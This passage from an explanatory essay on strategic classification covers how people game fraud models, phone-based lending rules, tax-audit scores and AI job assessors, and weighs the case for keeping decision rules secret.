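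Retraining can recover much of the loss, but it recovers less when labels arrive late. Suppose a model catches 80 percent of fraud on the day its training data ends, and every month another tenth of all fraud moves to methods it can't detect. The table shows the average share of fraud caught under different retraining schedules.

| Retraining | Delay before the bank knows which payments were fraud | Fraud caught on average |
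|---|---|---|
| Every six months | One month | 48% |
| Every month | One month | 68% |
| Every day | One month | 72% |
| Every day | Two weeks | 76% |

In this example, retraining every month instead of every six months adds 20 points. Switching from monthly to daily retraining adds only four more, because labels still take a month to arrive. For a bank that already retrains monthly, getting customers to report fraud two weeks sooner helps as much as switching to daily retraining. The real numbers will depend on how quickly thieves change their methods, and on whether they change them faster when the bank updates its model faster, which the example ignores.

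Most public measurements of how classifiers decay come from spam. Dalvi and colleagues chose spam for their experiments partly because data were widely available, unlike in many other fields with an active opponent. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) found that spam classifiers tend to get worse as spammers change tactics. Its method uses several classifiers together to detect when performance might be falling, and retrains them only then. On real blog data, this needed significantly fewer rounds of retraining than a fixed schedule.

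Lowd and Meek's filters recovered almost completely after retraining, but fraud models probably recover less well, because a bank may wait weeks for a customer to dispute a payment, whereas an email user can report spam the day it arrives. *PiMRef* (2025), a paper on phishing, argues that attackers can always adapt more easily than defenders, because a detector trained on old attacks can learn about a new one only after it appears. Defenders can still protect money in other ways, such as holding a large transfer for a day so that the victim has time to notice the fraud.

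### Fake listeners

Music streaming services generally pay royalties according to how often people play a track. A fraudster can upload a track and collect royalties by having a computer program play it thousands of times, even if nobody likes the music. Generative AI has made it very cheap to produce such tracks. A fraudster with many tracks can spread the plays among them so that none looks suspiciously popular, much as a depositor splits cash into smaller sums to avoid scrutiny.

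According to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of plays, but Deezer found that up to 85 percent of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. Fraudulent plays of AI music would then be at most about 2.6 percent of all plays.

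Deezer concludes that people upload AI tracks mainly to commit fraud. Its figures don't quite establish this, because they are for plays, not tracks or uploaders. A few fraudsters could use automated programs to generate most of the plays, while thousands of hobbyists upload songs that hardly anyone hears. The figures also leave out any AI tracks and fake plays that Deezer failed to detect. Deezer sells its detection technology to other companies, so it gains if they see AI music as a serious threat.

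Deezer pays no royalties for fake plays it detects. It also keeps AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations, which makes it harder for those tracks to gain real listeners. In July 2026, it began removing AI-generated tracks that fraudsters had promoted with fake plays, along with any that nobody had played for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. Listeners can't help as much as email users do, because most can't recognize AI-generated music and automated plays generate no complaints. In a survey that Deezer commissioned from the polling company Ipsos, 97 percent of 9,000 people could not tell AI-generated songs from human-made music in a blind test.

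### A message for people claiming benefits

A fraud model can be used for research without blocking anyone. *Catch me if you can* (Hauser, Greene and DeCelles, 2025) describes how an unemployment agency in an American state used one to study who responds to a request for honesty. Claimants had to report every week whether they had worked, and the agency reduced their payment if they had earned money. A claimant who falsely reports no earnings is lying about a feature rather than changing it, and this lie is easy to tell because employers' reports arrive later.

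The experiment ran for three weeks in August and September 2016 and included 9,833 claimants, who made 22,457 weekly claims. Hauser and colleagues randomly assigned each person to see a message or not. The message appeared after the claimant reported no earnings and submitted the page. Some versions said that nearly everyone in the county reported their earnings accurately, while others mentioned checks, penalties or the effect on other unemployed people. A machine-learning model also gave each claim a risk score from 1 to 100, based on information such as the claimant's last job and behaviour on the website.

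Across all claimants, about 4.4 percent of claims without a message reported work, compared with 4.9 percent of claims with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among claims with a risk score of 80 or more, the share was 3.5 percent without a message and 7.1 percent with one. At lower scores, the messages made no significant difference. This makes sense if most claimants had no earnings, because a reminder to be honest would not change what they report.

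The agency audited too few claimants for Hauser and colleagues to tell which ones had lied, so they used the share of people who reported work as a proxy. Because the messages were randomly assigned, the extra reports in the high-risk group are good evidence that the messages worked, but some of those people may have forgotten a few hours of work rather than hidden them. The experiment also doesn't show how much fraud remained after the messages.

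In the high-risk band, the messages appeared 5,440 times and led people to report about 23,000 dollars in extra earnings, or a little over four dollars per message. Hauser and colleagues estimate that the messages could bring the state up to 400,000 dollars a year. A message also does less harm than a declined card payment when the prediction is wrong, since an honest person with a high score only has to read a few sentences and confirm the answer, whereas an honest cardholder may be unable to make a purchase.

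The agency kept the model's details confidential because it feared people would game it. Claimants had little reason to do so during the experiment, because a high score led only to a message. They would have more reason if the agency used the score to decide whom to audit. The messages might also lose their effect over time, since each claimant saw the same one every week and could learn that clicking past it usually had no consequences.

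## Does keeping the rule secret prevent gaming?

The state agency that tested messages on unemployment claimants kept its fraud model confidential because it feared gaming. Lenders, tax authorities and search companies often give the same reason for secrecy. Secrecy usually makes gaming harder, but people still respond to what they think the rule is, and some work it out. It also means that honest applicants can't prepare for the rule and outsiders can't easily find its mistakes. Whether secrecy is worth these drawbacks depends on how much worse the decisions would be if everyone knew the rule, which researchers tried to measure in a field experiment in Kenya.

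### A phone app in Nairobi

Many Kenyan lenders offer small loans through mobile phones, and about 27 percent of Kenyan adults owed money on such a loan in 2018. The lenders decide whom to lend to partly from how applicants use their phones. This helps them assess people with no credit history, but phone use is easy to change. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites the case of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months. The fraudster worked out the hidden rule, took 30,000 dollars in a day and vanished.

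Björkegren and colleagues built an app that imitated the lenders' apps, and 1,557 people in Nairobi installed it on their own phones. It recorded more than 1,000 features, such as the number of calls and texts, which apps people used and how full they kept the battery. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid small weekly rewards instead.

In the first stage, the researchers measured how hard each feature was to change. In some weeks, participants got the same payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In other weeks, the app offered a randomly chosen amount for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Because the amounts were random, the researchers could attribute changes in behaviour to the payments rather than to differences between the people who received them.

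In the second stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about 10 dollars) if it guessed from their phone use that they were, for example, high earners. The researchers already knew the true answers, mostly from an initial survey. Some participants faced an ordinary rule fitted to normal behaviour, and others faced a strategy-robust rule. The researchers also chose at random who could see the rule. Those who could see it learned how much each call or text was worth and got a calculator with sliders to try out different amounts. The rest learned only what the app was trying to guess and how much they could earn.

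### How hard is it to fake a text or a call?

The rule adds up features, each multiplied by a weight, and the result is the payment. If x is a list of someone's normal weekly behaviour and β the list of weights, the model predicts that the person will instead show

x*(β) = x + C⁻¹β,

where C is a table of manipulation costs, called the cost matrix, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. When each feature has its own separate cost c, this is the formula β/c from Hennessy and Goodhart's model, applied to every feature in turn. The matrix also allows for links between features. For instance, when the app paid people for missed incoming calls, they sent more texts as well, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. Most of these links were too weak to measure, so Björkegren and colleagues set them all to zero in the final estimates.

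| Behaviour | Estimated cost, c | Predicted change per cent offered |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 more texts |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2 more calls |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 more calls |
| Getting texts from more people | 6.04 | 0.2 more people |
| Lengthening the average call | 3.1 million | Almost none |

People found it easier to change their own actions than other people's actions toward them, and easier to change a total than an average. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change a feature as someone at the 10th.

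The ordinary rule for income added 0.625 cents for every call a person made and subtracted 0.395 cents for every text they sent, since high earners tended to call more and text less. By the formula, a typical person who knew this rule would make about one extra call and send 11 fewer texts. The strategy-robust rule kept most of the weight on calls but cut the penalty for each sent text to 0.107 cents, so a typical person who knew it would send only three fewer. It also replaced the number of texts received with the number of texts in the evening, which was somewhat harder to manipulate.

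A cruder alternative is to leave out the features that are easiest to fake. In the researchers' simulations, this made the rule harder to game but sometimes less accurate, because a feature that is easy to fake may still carry useful information.

As in the lending model, the differences between people matter most. When Björkegren and colleagues left these differences out of their model, it predicted which disclosed rules would do badly no better than a model that assumed nobody would game them.

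### What did disclosure cost?

The researchers compared what the app paid each person with what it would have paid based on the person's true traits. They squared the differences, averaged them and took the square root, so large mistakes counted more than small ones. The resulting errors cover all the traits the app estimated.

| Rule | Error when secret | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
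| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23 percent from $3.78, its level when the rule was secret. A decision-maker who switched to the strategy-robust rule when disclosing would see error rise by only 9.3 percent from the same baseline. The strategy-robust rule's own error was 11 percent higher when disclosed than when secret. The estimates are fairly uncertain, with 95 percent ranges of roughly 11 to 35 percent for the ordinary rule and 1 to 18 percent for the switch.

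People still tried to game the rule when they could not see it, but 61 percent of the estimated changes in their behaviour went against what it rewarded, compared with 26 percent when they could see it. Participants who knew only that the app was meant to identify high earners tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what would have raised their payment, though these changes may have been due to chance.

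The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) reports the same errors for the published version, so the two percentages are unchanged. But a check in the appendix weakens the first of them. Some participants had earlier been paid for the same behaviours that a rule later used, and this practice may have affected their response. When the researchers excluded these cases, the ordinary rule had an error of $5.12 when secret and $4.68 when disclosed, so disclosure did no measurable harm. The secret figure is very imprecise in this smaller group, so the result doesn't show that disclosure is harmless. The strategy-robust rule kept its advantage in this group. When both rules were disclosed, its error was 12 percent lower than the ordinary rule's, compared with 11 percent lower in the full sample.

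The choice of traits probably made disclosure look more harmful than it would be on average. The researchers preferred traits for which the two rules differed clearly, and they acknowledge that this favours rules sensitive to manipulation. One trait was how many texts a person had sent in their first week, which the app guessed from features that people could easily change. For income alone, disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by only about 4 percent, from $3.55 to $3.68, and the two disclosed rules did not differ significantly.

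However, the income rule had little accuracy to lose. Phone use explained less than 3 percent of the variation in income, so predicting income from it gave a typical error only about 1 percent smaller than assuming everyone earned the average. A lender with years of data might have a much better rule and lose more by disclosing it.

The stakes were modest too. Payments under the disclosed rules averaged between three and four dollars, a little less than a typical Kenyan digital loan at the time. People would presumably do more to get a mortgage, and they would have longer than a week to learn how. On the other hand, each rule had at most three features and came with a calculator, and few lenders could explain their rules that clearly.

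A decision-maker who wants to disclose a strategy-robust rule may not need to repeat such a long experiment. The researchers asked 171 people, most of them online survey workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to various payments. The guesses matched the measured costs only loosely (correlation 0.30). Yet in simulations of a disclosed income rule, the ordinary rule had an error of $3.88, compared with $3.64 for a rule based on the guesses and $3.59 for one based on the measured costs. For the intelligence rule, using the guesses made almost no difference. Rough knowledge of which features are easy to fake may therefore be enough to avoid the worst rules.

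Many organisations rely on secrecy and retraining instead. In simulations with the Kenyan costs, repeated retraining brought the ordinary rule close to the strategy-robust one after about four rounds, but further rounds made it worse. The rule for predicting intelligence ended up less accurate than if nobody had retrained it.

### How people misread a disclosed rule

People who can see a rule may still respond to it badly. In September 2024, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh asked 100 Americans to advise a relative who was applying to college (*The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, 2024). An AI system would score the application, and a bar chart showed the true weight of each part. Participants had 10 hours to divide among the parts. Each of the first four hours spent on a part raised its score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5 points, and each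 further hour by 1 point.

| Parts of the application | Weights | Participants who found the best division |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Similar | 21 of 27 |
| Four | Similar | 14 of 25 |
| Two | Unequal | 5 of 24 |
| Four | Unequal | 1 of 24 |

When the weights were unequal, most people spent too little time on the most important part. In the version with four parts, they gave it about four hours too little on average. They also spent time on the least important part, an online professional profile, although every hour there was wasted. Some may have misjudged the weights, and others may have disliked leaving any part untouched.

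Most of these mistakes may have made little difference to the score, though. If the résumé counts for 75 percent and the cover letter for 25, the best way to divide ten hours is eight on the résumé and two on the letter, which raises the total score by 25 points. Someone who spends six hours on the résumé and four on the letter gains 23.75 points, which is 95 percent of the best possible gain but still counts as failing to find the best response. Ebrahimi and colleagues also paid participants for their time in a survey of about five minutes, and a real applicant would have more reason to think the decision through or ask for help.

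Such mistakes can make people worse at gaming, but Ebrahimi and colleagues show that whether they help the college depends on who makes them. If qualified applicants misread the rule and fall just short of the threshold, while unqualified ones overestimate what they need and comfortably pass it, the college makes worse decisions than if everyone had understood the rule perfectly. This can happen even if the college knows about the mistakes and chooses its rule accordingly.

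*Beyond Rational Illusion* considers three other ways people depart from the perfectly rational response. They may weigh the effort more heavily than the reward, have only a rough idea of where they stand, or overestimate small chances of success. A rule designed for rational people can therefore be too strict, because it guards against gaming that never happens, or too lenient, because some people go further than the designer expected. In a simulation with credit data, a rule designed for rational applicants was 76 percent accurate when applicants were rational and 70 percent when they were biased. A rule designed for biased applicants was 77 percent accurate when applicants were rational and 82 percent when they were biased. But this second rule was designed for the same kinds of bias that the simulated applicants had. Real applicants may have different biases, and the Kenyan experiment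 suggests that a designer should measure their behaviour before choosing a rule.

### When secrecy makes decisions worse

Suppose the college from the earlier examples secretly raises its threshold from 60 to 75 because every applicant can add up to 15 points. Applicants believe the threshold is still 60. Those with true scores between 60 and 75, who make up 15 percent of all applicants, do nothing because they think they already pass, and the college wrongly rejects them all. Those between 45 and 60 raise their scores to 60 and are rejected too. The college would have made no errors if it had announced the new threshold.

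*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls this difference the price of opacity, defined as a rule's error when people have to guess the rule minus its error when they know it. In the example, it is 15 percentage points. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues prove that if secrecy changes enough decisions compared with the errors a disclosed rule would make, the difference must be above zero, so disclosure is the better policy.

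This condition follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose the disclosed rule gets 2 percent of cases wrong, and secrecy changes the decision in 15 percent. With only two possible decisions, each change either corrects a mistake or creates one. At most 2 of the 15 percentage points can be corrections, so at least 13 must be new mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least 11 points. A good strategy-robust rule is particularly vulnerable to secrecy because it has few mistakes to correct and relies on qualified people to respond as the designer expected.

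Secrecy can also reduce errors. If all applicants believe the threshold is 60 and the college secretly uses 61, those who game their scores up to 60 fall short, and the college wrongly rejects only the 1 percent with true scores between 60 and 61. Qualified applicants above 61 don't have to game anything. But this works only if the college knows what applicants believe, and only until they learn the real threshold. In the full Kenyan sample, the app made smaller errors under both rules when people had to guess.

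Secrecy is riskier when the rule keeps changing. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* models people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. The longer their memory, the more mistakes a decision-maker who hides the rule may make in the worst case, compared with one who reveals every new rule. If people give each past rule 90 percent as much weight as the one that followed it, the worst case can be about ten times as bad. A decision-maker who hides the current rule has to predict how people will react to a mixture of old rules, some of which it may have abandoned because they didn't work.

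The result concerns the worst case and assumes that people have learned the past rules. People who know almost nothing about those rules may respond much less, as many Kenyan participants did.

### Working out a hidden rule

People can learn something about a secret rule from every decision it produces. In the simplest case, the rule compares one feature, scored from 0 to 100, with a hidden threshold. Someone who could apply repeatedly would need only about seven decisions to find the threshold to within a point, because each one can rule out half of the remaining range.

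An exact score reveals more about a rule than a yes or no. If a rule multiplies ten features by fixed weights and adds a constant, anyone who knows the features and scores of 11 suitably different cases can calculate the weights and the constant. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* by copying models from commercial online services almost perfectly, using only the inputs they sent and the outputs they received. Copying more complicated models generally took many more inputs.

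Someone who only wants a better decision doesn't need to work out the whole rule. A spammer, for example, may need only a short list of words that the filter treats as innocent. A secret rule is hardest to infer when each attempt is hard to make and reveals little. A student who applies to a college once a year gets one answer, while a spammer can get thousands in an afternoon. An organisation can make the rule slower to infer by limiting repeated attempts or reporting a range instead of an exact score, but these measures also make it harder for honest people to correct their data.

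People can also pool what they learn. Couto and colleagues point to models in which people, with varying amounts of information about the rule, imitate others instead of calculating a best response. An applicant who copies a neighbour's successful application may game a rule without understanding it. A coaching company with 500 clients can compare their results and sell the conclusions. Secrecy may then favour people who can afford an intermediary over those who have to rely on rumours.

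Rumours can have good effects too. In a 2018 survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people named the hope of a larger digital loan among their top five reasons for keeping savings in a mobile money account. The lenders had not disclosed their rules, and the savers may have guessed wrong, but saving may well have made them better able to repay.

### Lotteries in the open

A decision-maker can disclose a rule and still leave the outcome uncertain by admitting people with a probability that depends on their score. Suppose the college announces that it will admit nobody below 50 and everyone above 70, and that between these scores each extra point raises the chance of a place by 5 percentage points. An applicant will add at most 15 points for a guaranteed place, so a 5-percentage-point increase in the chance is worth at most 0.75 points of effort. The extra point takes 1 point of effort to get, so nobody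 gains by gaming even though everyone knows the rule.

This lottery misclassifies 5 percent of applicants, half of them unqualified people it admits and half qualified people it rejects. A fixed threshold of 70 would also misclassify 5 percent, but every applicant with a true score between 55 and 70 would game it. The lottery saves them that effort, but an applicant with a score of 62, who is qualified, has only a 60 percent chance of getting a place.

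Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, prove that randomised rules are necessary to get the best result if we count both accuracy and the effort that qualified people waste on gaming. In many natural cases, the best rule is one that nobody has any reason to game. They also find that such a rule works only if the decision-maker can commit to it. Since nobody games the lottery, the college sees everyone's true score and knows exactly who is qualified, so it will be tempted to ignore the lottery and admit everyone above 60. Once applicants expect this, they will start to game their scores again.

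Secrecy also creates uncertainty, but its effect on gaming is harder to predict. In Björkegren and colleagues' model, uncertainty about the weights does not change how much people game on average if they care only about the expected payment, but it discourages gaming if they dislike risk. Secrecy can also lead people to make different guesses about the rule, so that some qualified applicants make no effort because they wrongly think they have no chance. In an open lottery, applicants at least know their chances.

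### Is gaming a good reason for secrecy?

Legal scholars disagree about how often the fear of gaming justifies a secret rule. In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) argue that much of the debate wrongly treats the world in which algorithms operate as static. People change their behaviour, the rule's owner responds, and each move can affect accuracy, fairness and people's freedom. Disclosure laws influence these responses, so lawmakers should consider how people will use what they learn. The case of Colombia's poverty score supports this view, since manipulation became visible only after officials received the formula.

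Cofone and Strandburg accept that some rules need protection, but they call blanket claims about gaming overblown and want a rule's owner to justify secrecy case by case. The Kenyan estimates support examining features one at a time. A lender would invite gaming by disclosing the weight on sent texts but would risk very little by disclosing the weight on average call length. If only one feature is easy to fake, the risk of gaming doesn't justify hiding the whole rule.

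The experiment partly supports both sides, since disclosure did real damage to the ordinary rule in the full sample but much less to the strategy-robust one. If an organisation has never tried to make its rule harder to game, we can't infer how much disclosure would damage a more robust rule from how much it would damage the current one.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people who face certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic" involved. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained this right in a case about the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment indicated poor creditworthiness.

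The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. If a company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. National law can't automatically rule out access when a trade secret is involved.

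The dispute was about trade secrets rather than gaming, but the kind of explanation matters for both. A customer who learns that owing 400 euros less would have changed the decision knows what to do next without knowing the rest of the formula. The customer might pay off the debt, which is improvement, or move it elsewhere for a month, which is gaming. Gaming is less likely when the explanation is based on a feature that is hard to fake.

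Since the 1970s, applicants refused credit in the United States have had a right under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to the specific main reasons. A lender can't just say that the score was too low. But the official commentary on the rules advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence", for example, without saying how long would have been long enough.

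Such a notice discloses some of the features but not their weights or the threshold, so it protects the lender's formula reasonably well from any one applicant. A company that collected thousands of notices could learn more, such as which reasons appear most often for people with certain kinds of credit file. SCHUFA's new score in Germany has published criteria, which give people more information than either a list of reasons or a single example of what would have changed the result.

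### The secret tax-audit score

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has a stronger case for secrecy. It gives tax returns a score, known as DIF, that estimates how likely an audit is to change the tax due, and it keeps the formula secret. Since 1981, the law has allowed it to withhold its standards for choosing which returns to audit if disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement.

The rules about how much tax people owe are public, so an honest taxpayer can fill in a return correctly without knowing the DIF formula. Unlike college applicants, who have to reach a threshold, taxpayers don't need a certain DIF score to prove that they deserve something. Keeping the formula secret therefore causes little of the harm that comes from qualified people guessing a rule wrongly.

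Secrecy also deters lies that would be safe if people knew the threshold. Suppose the IRS audited everyone who claimed more than 5,000 dollars for a certain deduction and nobody else. If taxpayers knew this, they could falsely claim 4,900 without risking an audit. If they knew only that the threshold was between 3,000 and 7,000, with every value equally likely, a false claim of 4,900 would carry a 47.5 percent risk of an audit.

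The IRS also audits some returns at random and uses the results to update its formula. These audits give it information about returns the score would have missed. Disclosure can't help anyone avoid them, because no change to a return affects its chance of being picked.

But secrecy with a good purpose can still hide unfair treatment. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and addresses. Much of the difference arose among people who claimed a tax credit for low-income workers, and it came from how the IRS chose returns rather than from more cheating by Black claimants. The researchers found this using confidential tax records. A taxpayer who sees only their own return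 and perhaps an audit letter could not have found it.

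## Are human decision-makers harder to game than machines?

A job interviewer or an essay marker may rely on their own judgement, with no formula to publish or keep secret. People often assume that this makes them harder to game than a machine. It could, either because people are more reluctant to deceive a person or because a person is harder to mislead. There is fairly good evidence that people lie more readily to machines, but much less evidence about whether humans or machines are easier to mislead.

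### Do people try harder with a machine?

In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) asked students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times at home and report the results. Each successful toss earned 2 Swiss francs (about 2 dollars), and nobody could check the reports. Some students reported to a researcher by voice call or text chat. Others filled in an online form or called an automated system that played recordings of a researcher's voice.

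Honest students should report success in about half their tosses. If students report a share m of their failures as successes, the share of successes they report is p = 0.5 + 0.5m, so m = 2p − 1. Those who used the online form reported success in about 61.7 percent of their tosses, which means they misreported about 23.4 percent of their failures.

| How students reported | Share of failures misreported |
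|---|---|
| Voice call to a person | 7.6% |
| Text chat with a person | 11.8% |
| Call to an automated voice | 20.2% |
| Online form | 23.4% |

Students who reported to a machine were also more likely to claim eight or more successes (20.9 percent, compared with 8.4 percent of those who reported to a person). Chance alone would produce 5.5 percent. Claims of six or seven successes, which look less suspicious, were about equally common in both groups. No student risked punishment, so those who reported to a person were probably avoiding embarrassment. In the earlier models' terms, a human listener adds to the manipulation cost even if they can't do anything about a lie.

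In a second experiment, students could choose between the call and the form. About half chose each, but students were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra success they had reported in an earlier round. An insurer that takes claims both online and by phone may therefore receive more of its false claims online.

These students lied about a feature rather than changing it, and neither the researchers nor the machines judged what they reported. The experiment measures how readily people cheat in front of a machine, but not how easy a machine is to fool.

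#### Guessing what an AI wants

Across 12 studies with 13,342 participants, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) found in *AI assessment changes human behavior* that people described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive to an AI than to a person. In one study, participants rated how analytically they approach tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI. The increase over the unassessed average was more than twice as large for the AI as for the human.

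In another study, 1,789 people ranked four analytical and four intuitive traits by how well each described them, and the ranking affected whether they got into a pool of research participants. The ranks of the analytical traits add up to 10 for someone who puts them all first and 26 for someone who puts them all last. The median total was 18, the midpoint, for people who expected a person to judge the ranking, and 16 for those who expected an algorithm.

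The researchers had not told participants what the algorithm valued. Another group, asked to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, ranked the analytical traits lower than people facing a human assessor did. Participants were responding to a rule they had imagined, much like the Kenyans who had to guess what the phone app rewarded.

This is an attempt at gaming, because people changed how they described themselves but presumably not how they think. But the studies don't show whether the attempt would work on a real assessor. Goergen and colleagues calculate that if an employer accepted everyone who rated themselves above 6, 27 percent of participants would get the job only under AI assessment. A higher threshold would correct for this only if everyone shifted equally, but the shift seemed to be larger among younger people. Age was the only one of many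 personal characteristics that made a significant difference, so this finding may be due to chance.

#### Captions for a person or for ChatGPT

For *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), Almog, Lippman and Martin paid 208 online workers in November 2024 to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 pictures of daily life. They told about half the workers that a person would grade the captions and the rest that ChatGPT would. Both groups knew that the grades would depend on how interesting, effortful and accurate the captions were. A caption in the top 30 percent for its picture earned an extra dollar.

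The researchers then had ChatGPT and three graduate students grade every caption from 0 to 9, whichever judge the worker had expected.

| | Workers who expected a person | Workers who expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from people | 4.97 | 5.07 |
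| Average grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |

The human graders gave slightly higher grades to the workers who expected ChatGPT, mainly because those workers wrote captions that were 22 characters longer. An extra 100 characters raised the human grade by about 1 point and ChatGPT's by about 0.5. Length alone should therefore have raised the human grades by about 0.22 points and ChatGPT's by 0.11, but the human grades rose by only 0.10 and ChatGPT's fell by 0.27. At a given length, both rated these workers' captions lower, by 12 to 21 percent of a standard deviation depending on the measure. This result holds after accounting for each worker having written many captions.

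Pasting suggests the workers used outside tools, though it doesn't prove they used AI. Only 13 of the 208 said they had used something like ChatGPT. The researchers also offered workers a dollar for correctly predicting whether detection software would flag any of their captions, and 29 said it would. Pasting explains why the workers who expected ChatGPT were faster, but not why their captions were worse, since people gave higher grades to captions with pasted text.

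Whether pasting is gaming depends on what the employer wants. An employer that wants good captions may not care who wrote them, but one that wants to know who writes well will learn little from pasted text. The researchers had not restricted pasting. Writing longer captions with less care isn't necessarily gaming either. Workers who expected a human judge said that a high score would make them happier, regardless of the money (4.41 compared with 4.09 on a scale of 1 to 5), so they may simply have cared more about doing well.

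Almog and colleagues therefore measured a change in behaviour that may include some gaming. They also suggest that workers assessed by a person kept their captions short because they thought people would prefer that. If so, the workers were wrong, because the human graders rewarded length more than ChatGPT did.

### Made-up stories in job interviews

Job interviews give people a reason and an opportunity to lie. *An Investigation of Situational and Dispositional Antecedents of Faking Intentions* distinguishes faking, where an applicant consciously distorts an answer, from honest impression management, where they emphasise skills they really have. For example, an applicant who claims a colleague's project as their own is faking, while one who talks mostly about their own best project is managing an impression honestly.

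Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues, in *From Opacity to Transparency*, asked 466 people to record video answers to two interview questions. They told one group that a person would evaluate the video, a second that an AI would, and a third that an AI would, with an explanation of what it would assess and how. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had made up stories, invented accomplishments or borrowed other people's experiences. On a scale from 1 to 7, those facing the unexplained AI rated their deception 0.45 points higher than those facing a person did. Those given the explanation reported about the same amount of deception as those facing a person.

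The researchers found a similar pattern when 398 people applied for a real job that paid $50 for two hours' work. The average rating for made-up stories was about 1.5, so most applicants reported making up little or nothing. According to the University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?*, applicants said they had to embellish because they didn't know what to expect. An employer that keeps its criteria secret to prevent gaming may therefore encourage lying.

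A smaller field study of 144 pairs of applicants and interviewers, *Comparing job applicant deception in asynchronous vs synchronous video interviews* (Suen and Hung, 2025), found the opposite effect. Applicants invented less when an AI helped to assess them. The applicants may have feared that the software would catch them, or a human interviewer's involvement may have kept them more honest. *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces* (2024) reports that some AI interfaces increased applicants' faking and others reduced it. Whether people lie more to an AI interviewer probably depends on what they think it can detect.

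#### Did the machine believe them?

In the experiment with 466 people, an interview company's software scored those facing the unexplained AI at an average of 61.4 out of 100, compared with 56.8 for those facing a person. Human raters, by contrast, gave lower marks to the applicants who faced the unexplained AI. In the study with a real job, these applicants' marks were about 0.4 of a standard deviation below those of applicants who had expected a human evaluator.

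The software and the human raters had different tasks, so these results don't establish that people can see through lies and machines can't. The software analysed facial expressions to estimate traits such as politeness and trustworthiness, and did not assess whether the stories were plausible. The human raters judged whether an applicant should go on to the next stage, and in the study with a real job they had also read a sample of the applicant's writing. Applicants facing the unexplained AI were also more stressed, so the raters may have marked them down partly for seeming nervous.

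The same raters were not very good at identifying individual liars. They scored each interview's credibility using a checklist of 14 signs of a truthful account, such as unusual details and spontaneous corrections. The correlation between this score and how much the applicant admitted to inventing was only −0.13, so the score accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in admitted invention. Raters can be slightly more suspicious of a group of applicants as a whole and still be wrong about many of its members.

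### How well do people detect lies?

Other research on interviews suggests that applicants often mislead people. *Individual Difference Variables and the Occurrence and Effectiveness of Faking Behavior* cites studies in which applicants told more than two lies per interview on average, and over 90 percent admitted to at least one. Many of these lies are probably small. In studies cited in *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (Peck and Levashina, 2017), 85 to 99 percent of students admitted to slightly improving their image.

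Suen and Hung found that interviewers had difficulty detecting deception, except for extensive faking in recorded interviews. According to *Once an Impression Manager, Always an Impression Manager?*, people who code interviews for research generally can't tell honest from deceptive impression management either.

Peck and Levashina cite an earlier meta-analysis in which impression management had a correlation of 0.47 with interview ratings but only 0.15 with later ratings of job performance. Squaring these correlations shows that impression management accounted for about 22 percent of the differences in interview ratings and 2 percent of those in job ratings. If interviewers were rewarding only real ability, we would expect the two figures to be closer. However, neither correlation separates honest tactics from lies, and supervisors' ratings measure job performance imperfectly.

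Software designed to detect deception may do better than people. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant Is Selling and/or Lying*, Suen, Hung and colleagues report that their models, trained on applicants' facial expressions and head movements, identified deceptive tactics much more accurately than human interviewers did. The researchers relied on applicants' own reports to determine who had used these tactics, and those reports may have been incomplete. Applicants who knew that software tracked certain movements might also learn to control them, as spammers learned to avoid suspicious words.

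### Is human judgement harder to exploit?

Even if human decision-makers aren't good at detecting lies, they may be harder to game than machines simply because applicants can't easily find out what works on them.

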